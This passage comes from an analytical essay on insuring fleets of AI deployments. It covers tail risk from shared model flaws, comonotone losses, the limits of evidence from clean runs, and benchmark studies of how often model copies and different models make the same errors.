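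The expected total is $2 million from the flaw and $8 million from idiosyncratic failures, or $10 million, as before. At 99.5%, the theorem gives an ES per deployment of

$100,000 × 0.002/0.005 + $800 = $40,800,

which is $408 million for the fleet. In a flaw year the fleet loses about $1 billion. Flaw years make up two-fifths of the worst 0.5% of cases, and they contribute $400 million to the average.

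With independent losses, the same fleet had an ES of $13.0 million, so its unexpected loss has risen from $3 million to $398 million. An insurer looking at any one customer would see no change. The next table varies the shared part while keeping each deployment's total risk at 1%.

| Yearly chance of the shared flaw | Correlation between two deployments | Effective number | Fleet ES at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
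| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | $10 million |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 98 | $30 million |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 10 | $209 million |
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 5 | $408 million |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 2 | $1,005 million |

The last column gives the theorem's limit, and the true figures for 10,000 deployments are up to about $3 million higher. The second row is the most troubling for an insurer because a flaw that appears once in 10,000 years more than doubles the fleet's ES. The insurer could not tell from any claims record whether the flaw's probability was 0.01% or zero.

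A supervisor who used VaR would miss the flaw. The flaw has a 0.2% chance, so it lies beyond the 99.5% threshold, and the losses below the threshold come only from the 0.8% idiosyncratic risk. The fleet's VaR is under $11 million, less than the $12.7 million for 10,000 fully independent deployments. Gordy describes the same effect in lending. As borrowers depend more on the common factor, VaR can shrink while the probability of a catastrophic loss increases. If the borrowers all default together or not at all, and the chance of default is smaller than the tail beyond the threshold, VaR is zero.

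The example assumes that the flaw costs every deployment the full $100,000, but losses in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were spread much less evenly. If the flaw costs only one deployment in ten that amount, the shared term falls from $400 million to $40 million and the fleet's ES falls to $48 million. That is still almost six times the expected total, which is now $8.2 million. The share of deployments a flaw affects matters as much as its probability, because the formula multiplies the two.

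### Agents that react to each other

So far, each deployment has responded only to its own inputs and to the shared shock. Agents also read each other's output and use each other as tools, so one agent's mistake can lead others into similar ones. Nagaraj and Lee add this to their model by letting each agent's loss include a fraction λ of the average loss of all the others, where 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Each agent's loss appears in the averages of the n − 1 others, with a weight of 1/(n − 1) in each. The mean of all those averages is therefore the fleet's own average, A. Averaging the equation over the fleet gives

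A = MB + λA + ξ̄, so A = (MB + ξ̄)/(1 − λ),

where ξ̄ is the average idiosyncratic loss. This is their Theorem 2.16. Reaction multiplies everything by 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the fleet with the 0.2% flaw would have an expected total of $20 million and an ES of $816 million.

In this model, reaction does not make a fleet dangerous if the fleet has no shared flaw. Without a common shock, the idiosyncratic losses average out to μ, and the multiplier acts on a constant. The average loss approaches μ/(1 − λ), which is higher than μ but just as predictable, and a large fleet's ES is barely above its expected loss. An insurer could charge for the higher loss in the premium. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that anyone who calls interaction between agents a systemic risk should explain what the interaction amplifies.

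Their Theorem 2.18 gives an example in which agents defer to each other more under stress, for instance when time is short or their own evidence is thin. The strength of this reaction, λ, has a low value λ₀ in calm years and a higher value λ₁ in stressed years, so the average loss approaches μ/(1 − λ₀) in calm years and μ/(1 − λ₁) in stressed years. Here λ is the shared factor Z. This happens even if every agent runs a different model and has no exposure to any common flaw, so replacing copies with a variety of models would not help.

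The effect is modest unless λ₁ is close to 1. Take 10,000 agents with no shared flaw and an expected loss of $1,000 each. They don't influence each other in calm years, but in stressed years, which occur with probability 0.2%, λ rises to λ₁ = 0.5. The total loss is about $10 million in a calm year and $20 million in a stressed one, and the 99.5% ES is $14 million. λ₁ would have to be about 0.99 for the ES to match the $408 million produced by the shared flaw.

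Separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions reduces this risk slowly. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, ES exceeded the expected loss by 0.12 with one group, 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64, in their units. A market-wide panic would still affect all the groups.

The idea that agents become more deferential under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test that others had first run on financial professionals. Nobody had yet run the experiment under stress. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and copied the crowd less often. When instructed to maximize profit, they began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. So λ depends partly on operators' instructions,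 and operators who share a template could raise λ for many agents at once.

### Whether copies pool their evidence

A fleet with shared weights also has an advantage over a workforce of separate people. One accountant's year without mistakes is little evidence about the next accountant, but every run of a copy tests the weights that all the other copies use. Operators can therefore learn the fleet's failure rate very quickly, and one fix can repair a flaw in every copy. If the danger comes from uncertainty about the weights, experience ought to remove it.

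For ordinary failures, this reply is largely right. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out with 95% confidence. That rate is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean runs prove very little, since they leave open a failure rate as high as 25.9%. But 299 clean runs rule out a rate of 1%, and if each of 10,000 deployments makes 300 clean runs a day, one day is enough to rule out a rate of one in a million.

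The calculation assumes independent runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of failure can be different for a run that follows a failure. If failures cluster, a long clean streak is more likely at any given failure rate, so it is weaker evidence that the rate is low. The runs also have to be checked for failures, and if copies of the model do the checking, they may all overlook the same mistake. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that when AI agents share part of their errors in reading evidence, adding more agents raises the total information only up to a ceiling, for the same reason that the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

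Even with independent runs and perfect checking, the bound applies only to the kinds of input that the runs contained. Kaur's analysis makes the reason clear. Let q₁ be the chance that a run fails if the weights contain a certain flaw, and q₀ the chance if they do not. By Bayes' rule, N clean runs multiply the odds that the flaw exists by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ᴺ.

If no run includes the input that triggers the flaw, then q₁ equals q₀ and the ratio is 1 for every N. An insurer who gave the flaw a 0.2% chance before the first run should still give it a 0.2% chance after three billion clean runs.

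A very rare trigger is hardly easier to detect. If it appears in one input in ten million, three million runs have a 74% chance of missing it, so a clean record lowers the 0.2% only to about 0.15%. If the trigger is a tax form that everyone files in January, the 3/N bound would be correct for December's inputs but would not apply to January's.

Researchers on self-driving cars have the same problem with seasons. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a vehicle one failure probability for autumn and winter and another for spring and summer, when rain and poor visibility may be less common. Failure-free trips in one season count as evidence about the other only when combined with outside knowledge of how the two differ. Engineers can collect that knowledge for a known change like the weather, but not for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

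Pooled evidence is therefore strongest on the idiosyncratic 0.8%, which the insurer could already diversify, and weakest on the shared 0.2%. It still helps with shared flaws that testers know how to look for. Kaur points out that a procedure that nearly always exposes a flaw, and rarely raises a false alarm, gives as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. If a model fails a test 90% of the time with the flaw and 10% of the time without it, one clean run gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts of a kind on which the flaw would cause harm once in a thousand tries.

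Being able to fix every copy at once also helps, but mostly after the first losses. It doesn't lower the chance that the flaw exists, but it can limit how many deployments the flaw reaches. Reaching a tenth of them instead of all was the difference between $48 million and $408 million. Each fix also changes the system that produced the clean record, so the old runs count for the new version only as far as someone can show that the two behave alike.

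## What comonotone losses are and when copies produce them

With a 0.2% shared flaw, the fleet of 10,000 deployments has a 99.5% ES of $408 million. If each deployment kept its 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000, but all 10,000 always lost in the same years, the ES would be $1 billion. Actuaries call losses comonotone when they move together this completely. In *The concept of comonotonicity in actuarial science and finance*, Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues (2002) studied sums of losses whose individual distributions are known but whose dependence is unknown or too cumbersome to work with, a problem that insurers of AI deployments share.

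### Two equivalent definitions

Let a state be a complete description of how the year turns out for every deployment. Two losses L₁ and L₂ are comonotone if no two states rank them in opposite order. In symbols, for any states ω and ω′,

(L₁(ω) − L₁(ω′)) × (L₂(ω) − L₂(ω′)) ≥ 0.

If two deployments have comonotone losses and one loses more in a flood year than in a dry year, the other must lose at least as much in the flood year as in the dry one. A fleet is comonotone if every pair of its losses is comonotone.

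*Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) also gives the other standard definition, in which every loss is a nondecreasing function of one random quantity Z. Such losses meet the state-by-state condition because a higher Z cannot lower any of them. For the converse, let Z be the fleet's total loss. If the total is higher in one state than in another, some deployment loses more there, so no other deployment can lose less. If two states have the same total, every deployment must lose the same amount in both. Each loss therefore depends only on the total and never falls as the total rises.

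Every copy's loss depends on the same weights W, but that alone doesn't make the losses comonotone. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, point out that any set of losses, even independent ones, can be written as functions of a single random number. For example, if a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its odd-numbered decimal digits can set one deployment's loss and its even-numbered digits another's. The two losses are then independent, although the same number determines both.

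*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) notes that two losses can each be comonotone with a third without being comonotone with each other. An insurer therefore also cannot test a fleet by comparing each customer with one benchmark customer. Suppose A and B both lose $100,000 when a shared flaw appears, and have small, unrelated losses in other years. C loses money only when the flaw appears. C is comonotone with both A and B, but A and B are not comonotone with each other.

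### Why quantiles add

Let qᵢ(α) be the VaR of deployment i at level α, which is the α-quantile of its loss. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, qᵢ(U) has the same distribution as the deployment's loss. Using the same U for every deployment makes their losses comonotone without changing any marginal distribution, so every fleet has a comonotone counterpart. According to *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), this counterpart has the highest probability of joint losses that the marginal distributions allow. If two deployments each have a 1% chance of loss, the chance that both lose is 1% when their losses are comonotone and 0.01% when they are independent.

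The comonotone total is q(U) = q₁(U) + … + qₙ(U). De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty*, prove that its VaR at level α is q(α), the sum of the separate VaRs:

1. Since q never falls as U rises, the total can exceed q(α) only if U exceeds α. That has probability 1 − α, so the VaR is at most q(α).
2. Now take any amount a below q(α). Quantile functions are continuous from the left, so there is a level β slightly below α at which q(β) is still above a. The total exceeds a whenever U is at least β, which has a probability of 1 − β. This is more than 1 − α, so the VaR cannot be as low as a.

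ES is the average of the VaRs beyond its level, so it adds too. Nendel calls this property of a risk measure comonotonic additivity.

For example, let A lose $100,000 when U is above 0.99 and B lose $50,000 when U is above 0.98. The 99.5% VaR of the pair is $150,000. If the losses were independent, it would be $100,000, because A and B would both lose money in only one year in 5,000.

In a comonotone fleet, each new deployment needs as much capital as it would alone. At the 99.5% level, the unexpected loss is $99,000 for a single deployment and would still be $99,000 per deployment in a comonotone fleet of a million. If the losses were independent, it would be $26 per deployment in a fleet of that size.

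For ES, which is subadditive, the comonotone total is also the highest possible. VaR, however, can be higher when losses are not comonotone. The two independent deployments, each with a 0.4% chance of loss, had a combined 99.5% VaR of $100,000, but it would be zero if their losses were comonotone.

### Comonotone losses with a correlation below one

Two losses have a correlation of one only if one is a rising straight-line function of the other. Such losses are comonotone, but comonotone losses can also have a much lower correlation. For example, if U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, U and U¹⁰ rise together, but U¹⁰ stays near zero for most of the range. It is 0.001 when U is 0.5 and 0.35 when U is 0.9. The mean of Uᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so the covariance of U and U¹⁰ is 1/12 − 1/22, or about 0.038. Their standard deviations are 0.289 and 0.198, so their correlation is about 0.66.

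Comonotone losses can have a correlation well below 1 when they are rare. Suppose one deployment has a 1% chance of loss each year and another has a 0.2% chance, and the second loses only in years when the first does. These losses are comonotone, yet their correlation is only 0.45, the highest possible given those probabilities. An insurer that measured 0.45 might conclude that it had plenty of diversification when it had none.

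*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) describes linear correlation as a natural measure of dependence for risks whose joint distribution is multivariate normal or, more broadly, elliptical. If a deployment nearly always loses nothing and occasionally loses $100,000, its losses are far from normally distributed.

### Losses that align only in the worst cases

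A fleet's losses are not comonotone if customers have independent losses on top of a common shock. In one year without the shock, customer A may have a loss and B none, and in another the reverse may happen. A's loss is then larger in the first year and B's in the second, which violates the definition however damaging the shared flaw is when it appears.

Such a fleet can still come close to a weaker property. *Monotone tail functions* (2025) credits Cheung (2009) with the idea of upper comonotonicity, in which losses are perfectly aligned above a threshold and can depend on each other in any way below it. De Vecchi and colleagues build losses of this kind from given marginal distributions:

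- Draw U evenly between 0 and 1, and choose a cutoff γ, such as 0.998.
- If U is at most γ, draw each deployment's loss independently from the lower part of its own distribution.
- If U is above γ, give every deployment its own VaR at level U, so that all the losses rise together.

Each deployment keeps its original marginal distribution. With all-or-nothing losses and γ = 0.998, this is almost exactly the fleet with the 0.2% flaw.

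The main theorem concerns an insurer that knows the marginal distributions and can put an upper bound on the correlation, but can't show that the losses are independent. For any positive bound, there is a cutoff γ below 1 that keeps the correlation in the construction within it. The same is true of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, two measures based on the ranks of losses instead of their sizes. For losses with continuous distributions, these equal 1 − γ³ and 1 − γ², or about 0.003 and 0.002 when γ = 0.999. Few insurers could distinguish those values from zero using their claims records.

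At levels of γ and above, the VaR of the total is the same as for fully comonotone losses. The change can be abrupt. For the fleet with the 0.2% flaw, VaR is under $11 million at 99.5% but $1 billion at 99.9%, which is beyond the cutoff.

De Vecchi and colleagues' example has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default and an exposure of 1, and allows correlations of up to 0.1. Defaults are independent in the 99.9% of cases before the cutoff, and the 99.9% VaR calculated from those cases alone is 20. The VaR for all cases is 1,000, 50 times as high. Default records usually cover only a few decades, and 30 years of data have a 3% chance of containing a one-in-a-thousand-year event.

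This theorem shows only that an insurer cannot rule out an aligned tail, not that any real portfolio has one or is likely to. Any reason to expect one in a fleet has to come from how a flaw reaches many copies.

"However small the bound" also needs qualifying, because a smaller bound on the correlation pushes the cutoff closer to 1. Take deployments that each have a 1% chance of loss in a year. If all of them lose together in at least 0.5% of years, then any two of them both lose at least that often, so their correlation must be about 0.49 or more. An insurer that could establish a correlation below 0.1 would therefore rule out a complete loss at the 99.5% level, though not at 99.9%. This is hard to establish, because the correlation measured in years without the flaw will be about zero whether or not the true correlation is below 0.1.

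### Testing four kinds of fleet

Suppose a flaw may appear during the year, and if it does, it costs a tutoring service $5,000 and a payments company $2 million. If the flaw is the only source of loss, the two losses are comonotone despite their different sizes, because each is a fixed multiple of the same variable, which equals one if the flaw appears and zero if it does not.

The losses don't have to be proportional either. In a withdrawal like that of Fable 5, the shared quantity could be the number of days without the model. One business starts losing money on the first day, while another has a backup good enough for two weeks. Their losses are comonotone as long as neither loses less from a longer interruption. They stop being comonotone if the stakes vary for unrelated reasons, for instance because a law firm has a large filing due that week.

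A shared bias can cost one user money and benefit another. If home buyers and sellers rely on the same model to value houses, buyers pay too much when its estimates are too high, and sellers accept too little when they are too low. Both losses are functions of the same error, but the buyer's rises with it and the seller's falls, so they are not comonotone. The insurer can't offset one side's loss with the other's gain, because it covers the loss but collects none of the gain.

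Suppose the insurer covers 5,000 buyers and 5,000 sellers. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of an error that costs every buyer $100,000, and the same chance of one that costs every seller $100,000. The insurer pays $500 million in 0.2% of years. If all 10,000 customers instead lost together in 0.1% of years, it would pay $1 billion in those years. The 99.5% ES is $200 million in both cases, because the worst 0.5% of years includes every year with a loss. The 99.9% ES is $500 million for the buyers and sellers and $1 billion for the comonotone fleet. A fleet can therefore need the same capital as a comonotone one at one ES level and half as much at another.

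Whether a staged update produces comonotone losses depends on how the provider orders its customers. Suppose the provider releases each update to one group after another and stops when it notices a flaw. If the order is always the same, a flaw reaches the third group only after it has reached the first two. Each customer's loss is then a nondecreasing function of how far the release got, so the losses are comonotone, even though early customers face more risk than late ones. If the provider shuffles the order every time, one flaw may reach customer A but not customer B, and another may do the reverse. Shuffling therefore ends the comonotonicity and spreads the risk more fairly, but a flaw still reaches as many customers before the provider stops it.

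A flaw often makes failure more likely without making it certain. In one version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, a common shock raises the failure probability of the exposed agents, and each then fails or not independently of the others. For example, a shock with a yearly probability of 0.2% might raise each deployment's chance of a $100,000 loss from 0.8% to 50% across the fleet of 10,000. Chance determines which deployments fail in a shock year, so A may lose in one such year and B in another, and the losses are not comonotone. By the model's formula, the fleet's 99.5% ES is about $205 million, half the figure for a flaw that hits everyone and about a fifth of the comonotone total.

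Here the law of large numbers applies within the shock year, so about 5,000 deployments fail, with a standard deviation of only 50. If two insurers each cover half the fleet, both have about 2,500 losses in a shock year and about 40 in an ordinary year. The insurers' totals are nearly comonotone, although their customers' losses are not. A reinsurer covering both would get almost no diversification against the shock.

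### A simulation of 256 agents

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a fleet of customer-service agents, each handling a session with up to 12 steps at which it could do harm. An attack hits session i when

√0.55 × F + √0.45 × εᵢ < −1.88.

F is a random factor shared by the whole fleet, and εᵢ is specific to the session. Both have a standard normal distribution, and the threshold is set so that an attack occurs in 3% of sessions. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, so the chance of at least one over 12 steps rises from about 5% to about 91%. It also lowers the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5.

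They then calculated the capital needed per agent at the 99% level, leaving out irreversible transfers. The amounts are for one session, not a year. The last row of the table follows because quantiles add.

| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |
| 256 exactly comonotone agents | $2,245 |

Nagaraj and Lee call agents that share a model near-comonotone, and write elsewhere that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit" and that its charge is the comonotone sum. This is inconsistent with their own simulation, in which the expected loss is $59 per agent and pooling reduces the capital per agent from $2,245 to $782. That 65% reduction is 70% of the reduction that independent agents achieve. Charging the fleet the comonotone sum would require almost three times as much capital as it needs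 in the simulation.

The gap comes from the settings, under which an attack that hits one agent's session has about a 23% chance of also hitting another's. That chance would be 3% for independent agents and 100% for comonotone ones. Even when F is at its one-in-a-hundred worst, an attack hits only about 41% of the agents, and the rest have mostly ordinary losses.

If the weight of F rose from 0.55 to 1, an attack would hit every session or none, but the fleet's losses would still not be exactly comonotone if harmful actions varied independently between the attacked sessions. Because attacks occur 3% of the time and the expected loss per agent is $59, the average loss per agent in an attack could not exceed about $1,970. In a very large fleet, capital per agent would settle at or below that figure.

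The simulation supports Nagaraj and Lee's more general point that a shared factor limits the benefit of pooling. The shared-model fleet needs five times as much capital as the independent one ($782 versus $153), and a larger fleet would do little to close that gap. But the weight of 0.55 is illustrative, like the rest of their parameters, and the gap increases with that weight. An insurer therefore can't use the $782 figure to judge how close its own fleet is to being comonotone.

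## How often copies and different models make the same errors

Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, give the best available estimate of how often copies fail together. Researchers ask many copies of one model, or many different models, the same questions and count how often they get the same ones wrong.

### Repeated answers from one model

Fermi problems are questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee attendees drank at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems. They used 15 models of 3 billion to 72 billion weights, all open-weight (anyone can download them). Copies of the models worked in teams of 2 to 30. In the first round, every copy in a team received the same prompt and none saw another's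 answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 100,000 to a problem whose true answer is 1,000 has an error of +2. They split each error into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all problems, c is the further error that its copies share on one problem, and u is the error specific to a single answer. Averaging over more copies shrinks u but does not change μ or c.

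For the median model, c made up 90.6% of the variance in errors, so two answers from one model to the same problem had a correlation of 0.906. By the effective-number formula, 30 copies are then equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. A team of 30 copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

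The copies did not influence one another. On a fixed problem, their errors had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, similar to those Bay and Yearick found for repeated attempts at one math problem. For some models, the prompt varied between runs. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did not account for this variation, the correlation on a fixed problem rose as high as 0.65, because teammates shared a prompt that other teams did not have. Businesses that use the same application also share a prompt.

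When the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread within a team of five fell by 93%, while the variance of the shared error changed by less than 1%. By the last round, most of the copies often gave the same number, which was about as wrong as before. More random sampling changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

The correlation of 0.906 comes from small models with their reasoning modes switched off, on problems so hard for them that a single copy got the order of magnitude right only 12–34% of the time. The correlation was 0.887 on questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and 0.733 on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. On those 15 questions, teams of 30 copies of one model did reduce its error by 22%.

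More recent models also repeat their errors on work closer to what a business might insure. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Each system judged one statement for each of 30 contracts, 12 times in total, across four layouts of the request. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave 85 wrong answers out of 360. Of these, 72 came from six contracts on which it gave the same wrong answer all 12 times.

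Four of the systems then judged 93 more contracts. Errors repeated all 12 times accounted for 42% of the wrong or invalid answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and 74% of those from Jev, a system built for structured choices. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and no system's accuracy clearly improved.

Different instructions might make copies fail on different problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then changed the prompt for some attempts, telling the model to start from small cases, work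 backwards or classify the problem first. With three such mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38 problems.

Nitarach concludes that more diversity made performance worse, but runs with identical prompts ranged from 34 to 42, so we can't distinguish the three scores from the baseline. The scores do suggest that any benefit from varied prompts was small.

Nitarach's explanation is that attempts at a given problem were already negatively correlated, which left nothing for the prompts to remove. The evidence for this comes from the formula itself. For a problem with v correct attempts out of N, Nitarach estimates the correlation as

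[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)].

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every v between 1 and N − 1. The result is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.067 for 16, which are the values Nitarach reports, and it would be the same for any model. A strong correlation would show up in problems that all the attempts got right or all got wrong, but the formula is undefined for those problems.

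Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same weights with this reasoning switched on and off, using two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on five benchmarks. The whole study, which included other models, covered 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, by a median of 13 percentage points.

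Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. An insurer should care more about this drop than about whether wrong answers coincide, because if two copies give two clients different wrong tax figures, both clients still lose money. Whether wrong answers coincide matters for voting and for any check that relies on copies disagreeing.

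### Programs written by different people

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism compares their outputs. A second unit with different software might have saved Ariane 5, but only if separately written programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software. In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight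 and Leveson describe the individual versions as extremely reliable. Even so, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The result annoyed supporters of the method. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing the work. The experiment examined only whether versions fail independently, so it did not show that extra versions are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later found that using several versions can improve reliability even when they do not fail independently.

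The same paper reports that a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. It suggests that programmers working separately make the same mistakes because a specification is ambiguous in places, and people with similar training tend to misread it in the same way. The 27 programmers shared no code, and different language models have at least as much in common as they did, since the models learn from much of the same text.

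Programs written by AI may also fail together, for instance when one model writes separate billing software for a thousand businesses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes testing for this by running such programs on the same inputs. Earlier research on generated code had mostly measured its correctness, variety and quality.

### Different models on the same questions

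In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

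Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. If that trend has continued, today's models make more similar errors than the ones in this study. Two models from different companies chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

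These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An insurer can't use them to work out how often both are wrong. Models that otherwise have little in common can also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. On questions that some models missed, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

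The vote beat the average model, which was about 75% accurate, by almost ten points, so Manrique and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that voting does not help. The vote did worse than the four best models because it counted the weakest models' answers equally. Fifteen independent models with 75% accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The actual vote was wrong on about 16% of the questions instead of 2%, and the difference is a fair measure of how much the models' errors overlapped.

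Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and some of those were poor tests. One depended on a document the models had not received, and another was ambiguous.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) concentrates on these total failures, using 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen tested whether the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted this rate, using a method close to Vasicek's model of loans, with a hidden score on each problem in place of a borrower's assets. The predicted rate was 2.3% with every pair's correlation fitted to the data, and 2.1% with a single common factor.

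The 95% interval for the actual rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the prediction was too low. There was no shortfall for two models, but it grew with the number of models, and for 67 the actual rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. An earlier version of Chen's analysis had put this ratio at 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation.

Pairwise correlations can fail to show how often models all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. If the models are independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. Now suppose instead that either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Each model is still wrong half the time and every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong one time in four. Chen proves that this can happen with any number of models above two, so joint failures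 have to be counted directly, and measuring pairs more accurately would not help.

There were only 17 failures, compared with a predicted seven or eight, so about nine faulty answer keys among the 330 problems would be enough to create the whole gap. A faulty key makes every model that answered correctly look wrong. But Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where 18 models all failed 5 of 63 problems.

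The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence about whether the models' errors are independent, since 52 models guessing at random would all miss a given four-option question only about three times in ten million. Customers' questions rarely come with answer options, so the written version is the better guide to errors in deployment.

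Chen also measured correlations for repeated answers from one model and for six models of similar accuracy. These correlations are in the last row below, after three rows from Fortuna and Bertalanič.

| Test | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Highest effective number, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Science Olympiad estimates | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
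| Objects in containers | 0.73 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Chen's benchmark questions | 0.80 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Different models' errors are consistently less correlated than those of copies of one model. But when different models all answer the same question, they spread risk less than three independent models would, however many are used.

Some combinations of models may share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify these combinations without test questions. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compressed the answers separately and then together. If two texts take up much less space when compressed together, they share patterns. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this measure that text length and the mix of characters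 would explain, and treated the rest as a sign of how differently the two models produce their answers.

Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups, but the number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by only 0.4 per 100. A business might use such a measure to break a tie between backup models, but doing so would barely change an insurer's losses in its worst year.

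### Hard questions and shared defects

Language models could fail the same questions because the questions are hard, as a whole class of students might. In that case, their joint failures would not show that they share a defect.

Let q(x) be the chance that a model gets question x wrong. Suppose that two equally able models have nothing in common except the question. The chance that both are wrong is then the average of q(x)² over all questions, which equals

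(average of q)² + variance of q.

Suppose two models each have a 1% error rate on easy questions, which make up nine in ten, and a 91% error rate on the rest. Each model is wrong 10% of the time overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 1% of them. If the errors are independent only among questions of the same difficulty, both are wrong on 8.3%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.81. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce correlations as high as those in the table.

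Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper published by Future Shock with a bot as second author, tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median agreement between two models was 0.498, on a scale where zero means their errors overlap no more than their separate error rates would produce. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The median correlation in what the statistical model left unexplained was −0.018.

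The figures 0.498 and −0.018 measure different things, so they can't be read as a drop in one quantity. A value of −0.018 is still what we would expect if difficulty explained nearly all of the overlap. But it comes from only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, the 4% with enough answers in common, and Zinner has not released the individual results needed to recalculate it.

The adjustment can also hide shared errors, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how often the models fail on it. If every model had learned the same false tax rule from the same websites, questions about that rule would look hard, and the adjustment would remove the shared error that an insurer worries about. It would leave only the overlap specific to some pairs of models. The −0.018 is fair evidence that most pairs have little of this kind of overlap, but almost no evidence about defects common to all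 models.

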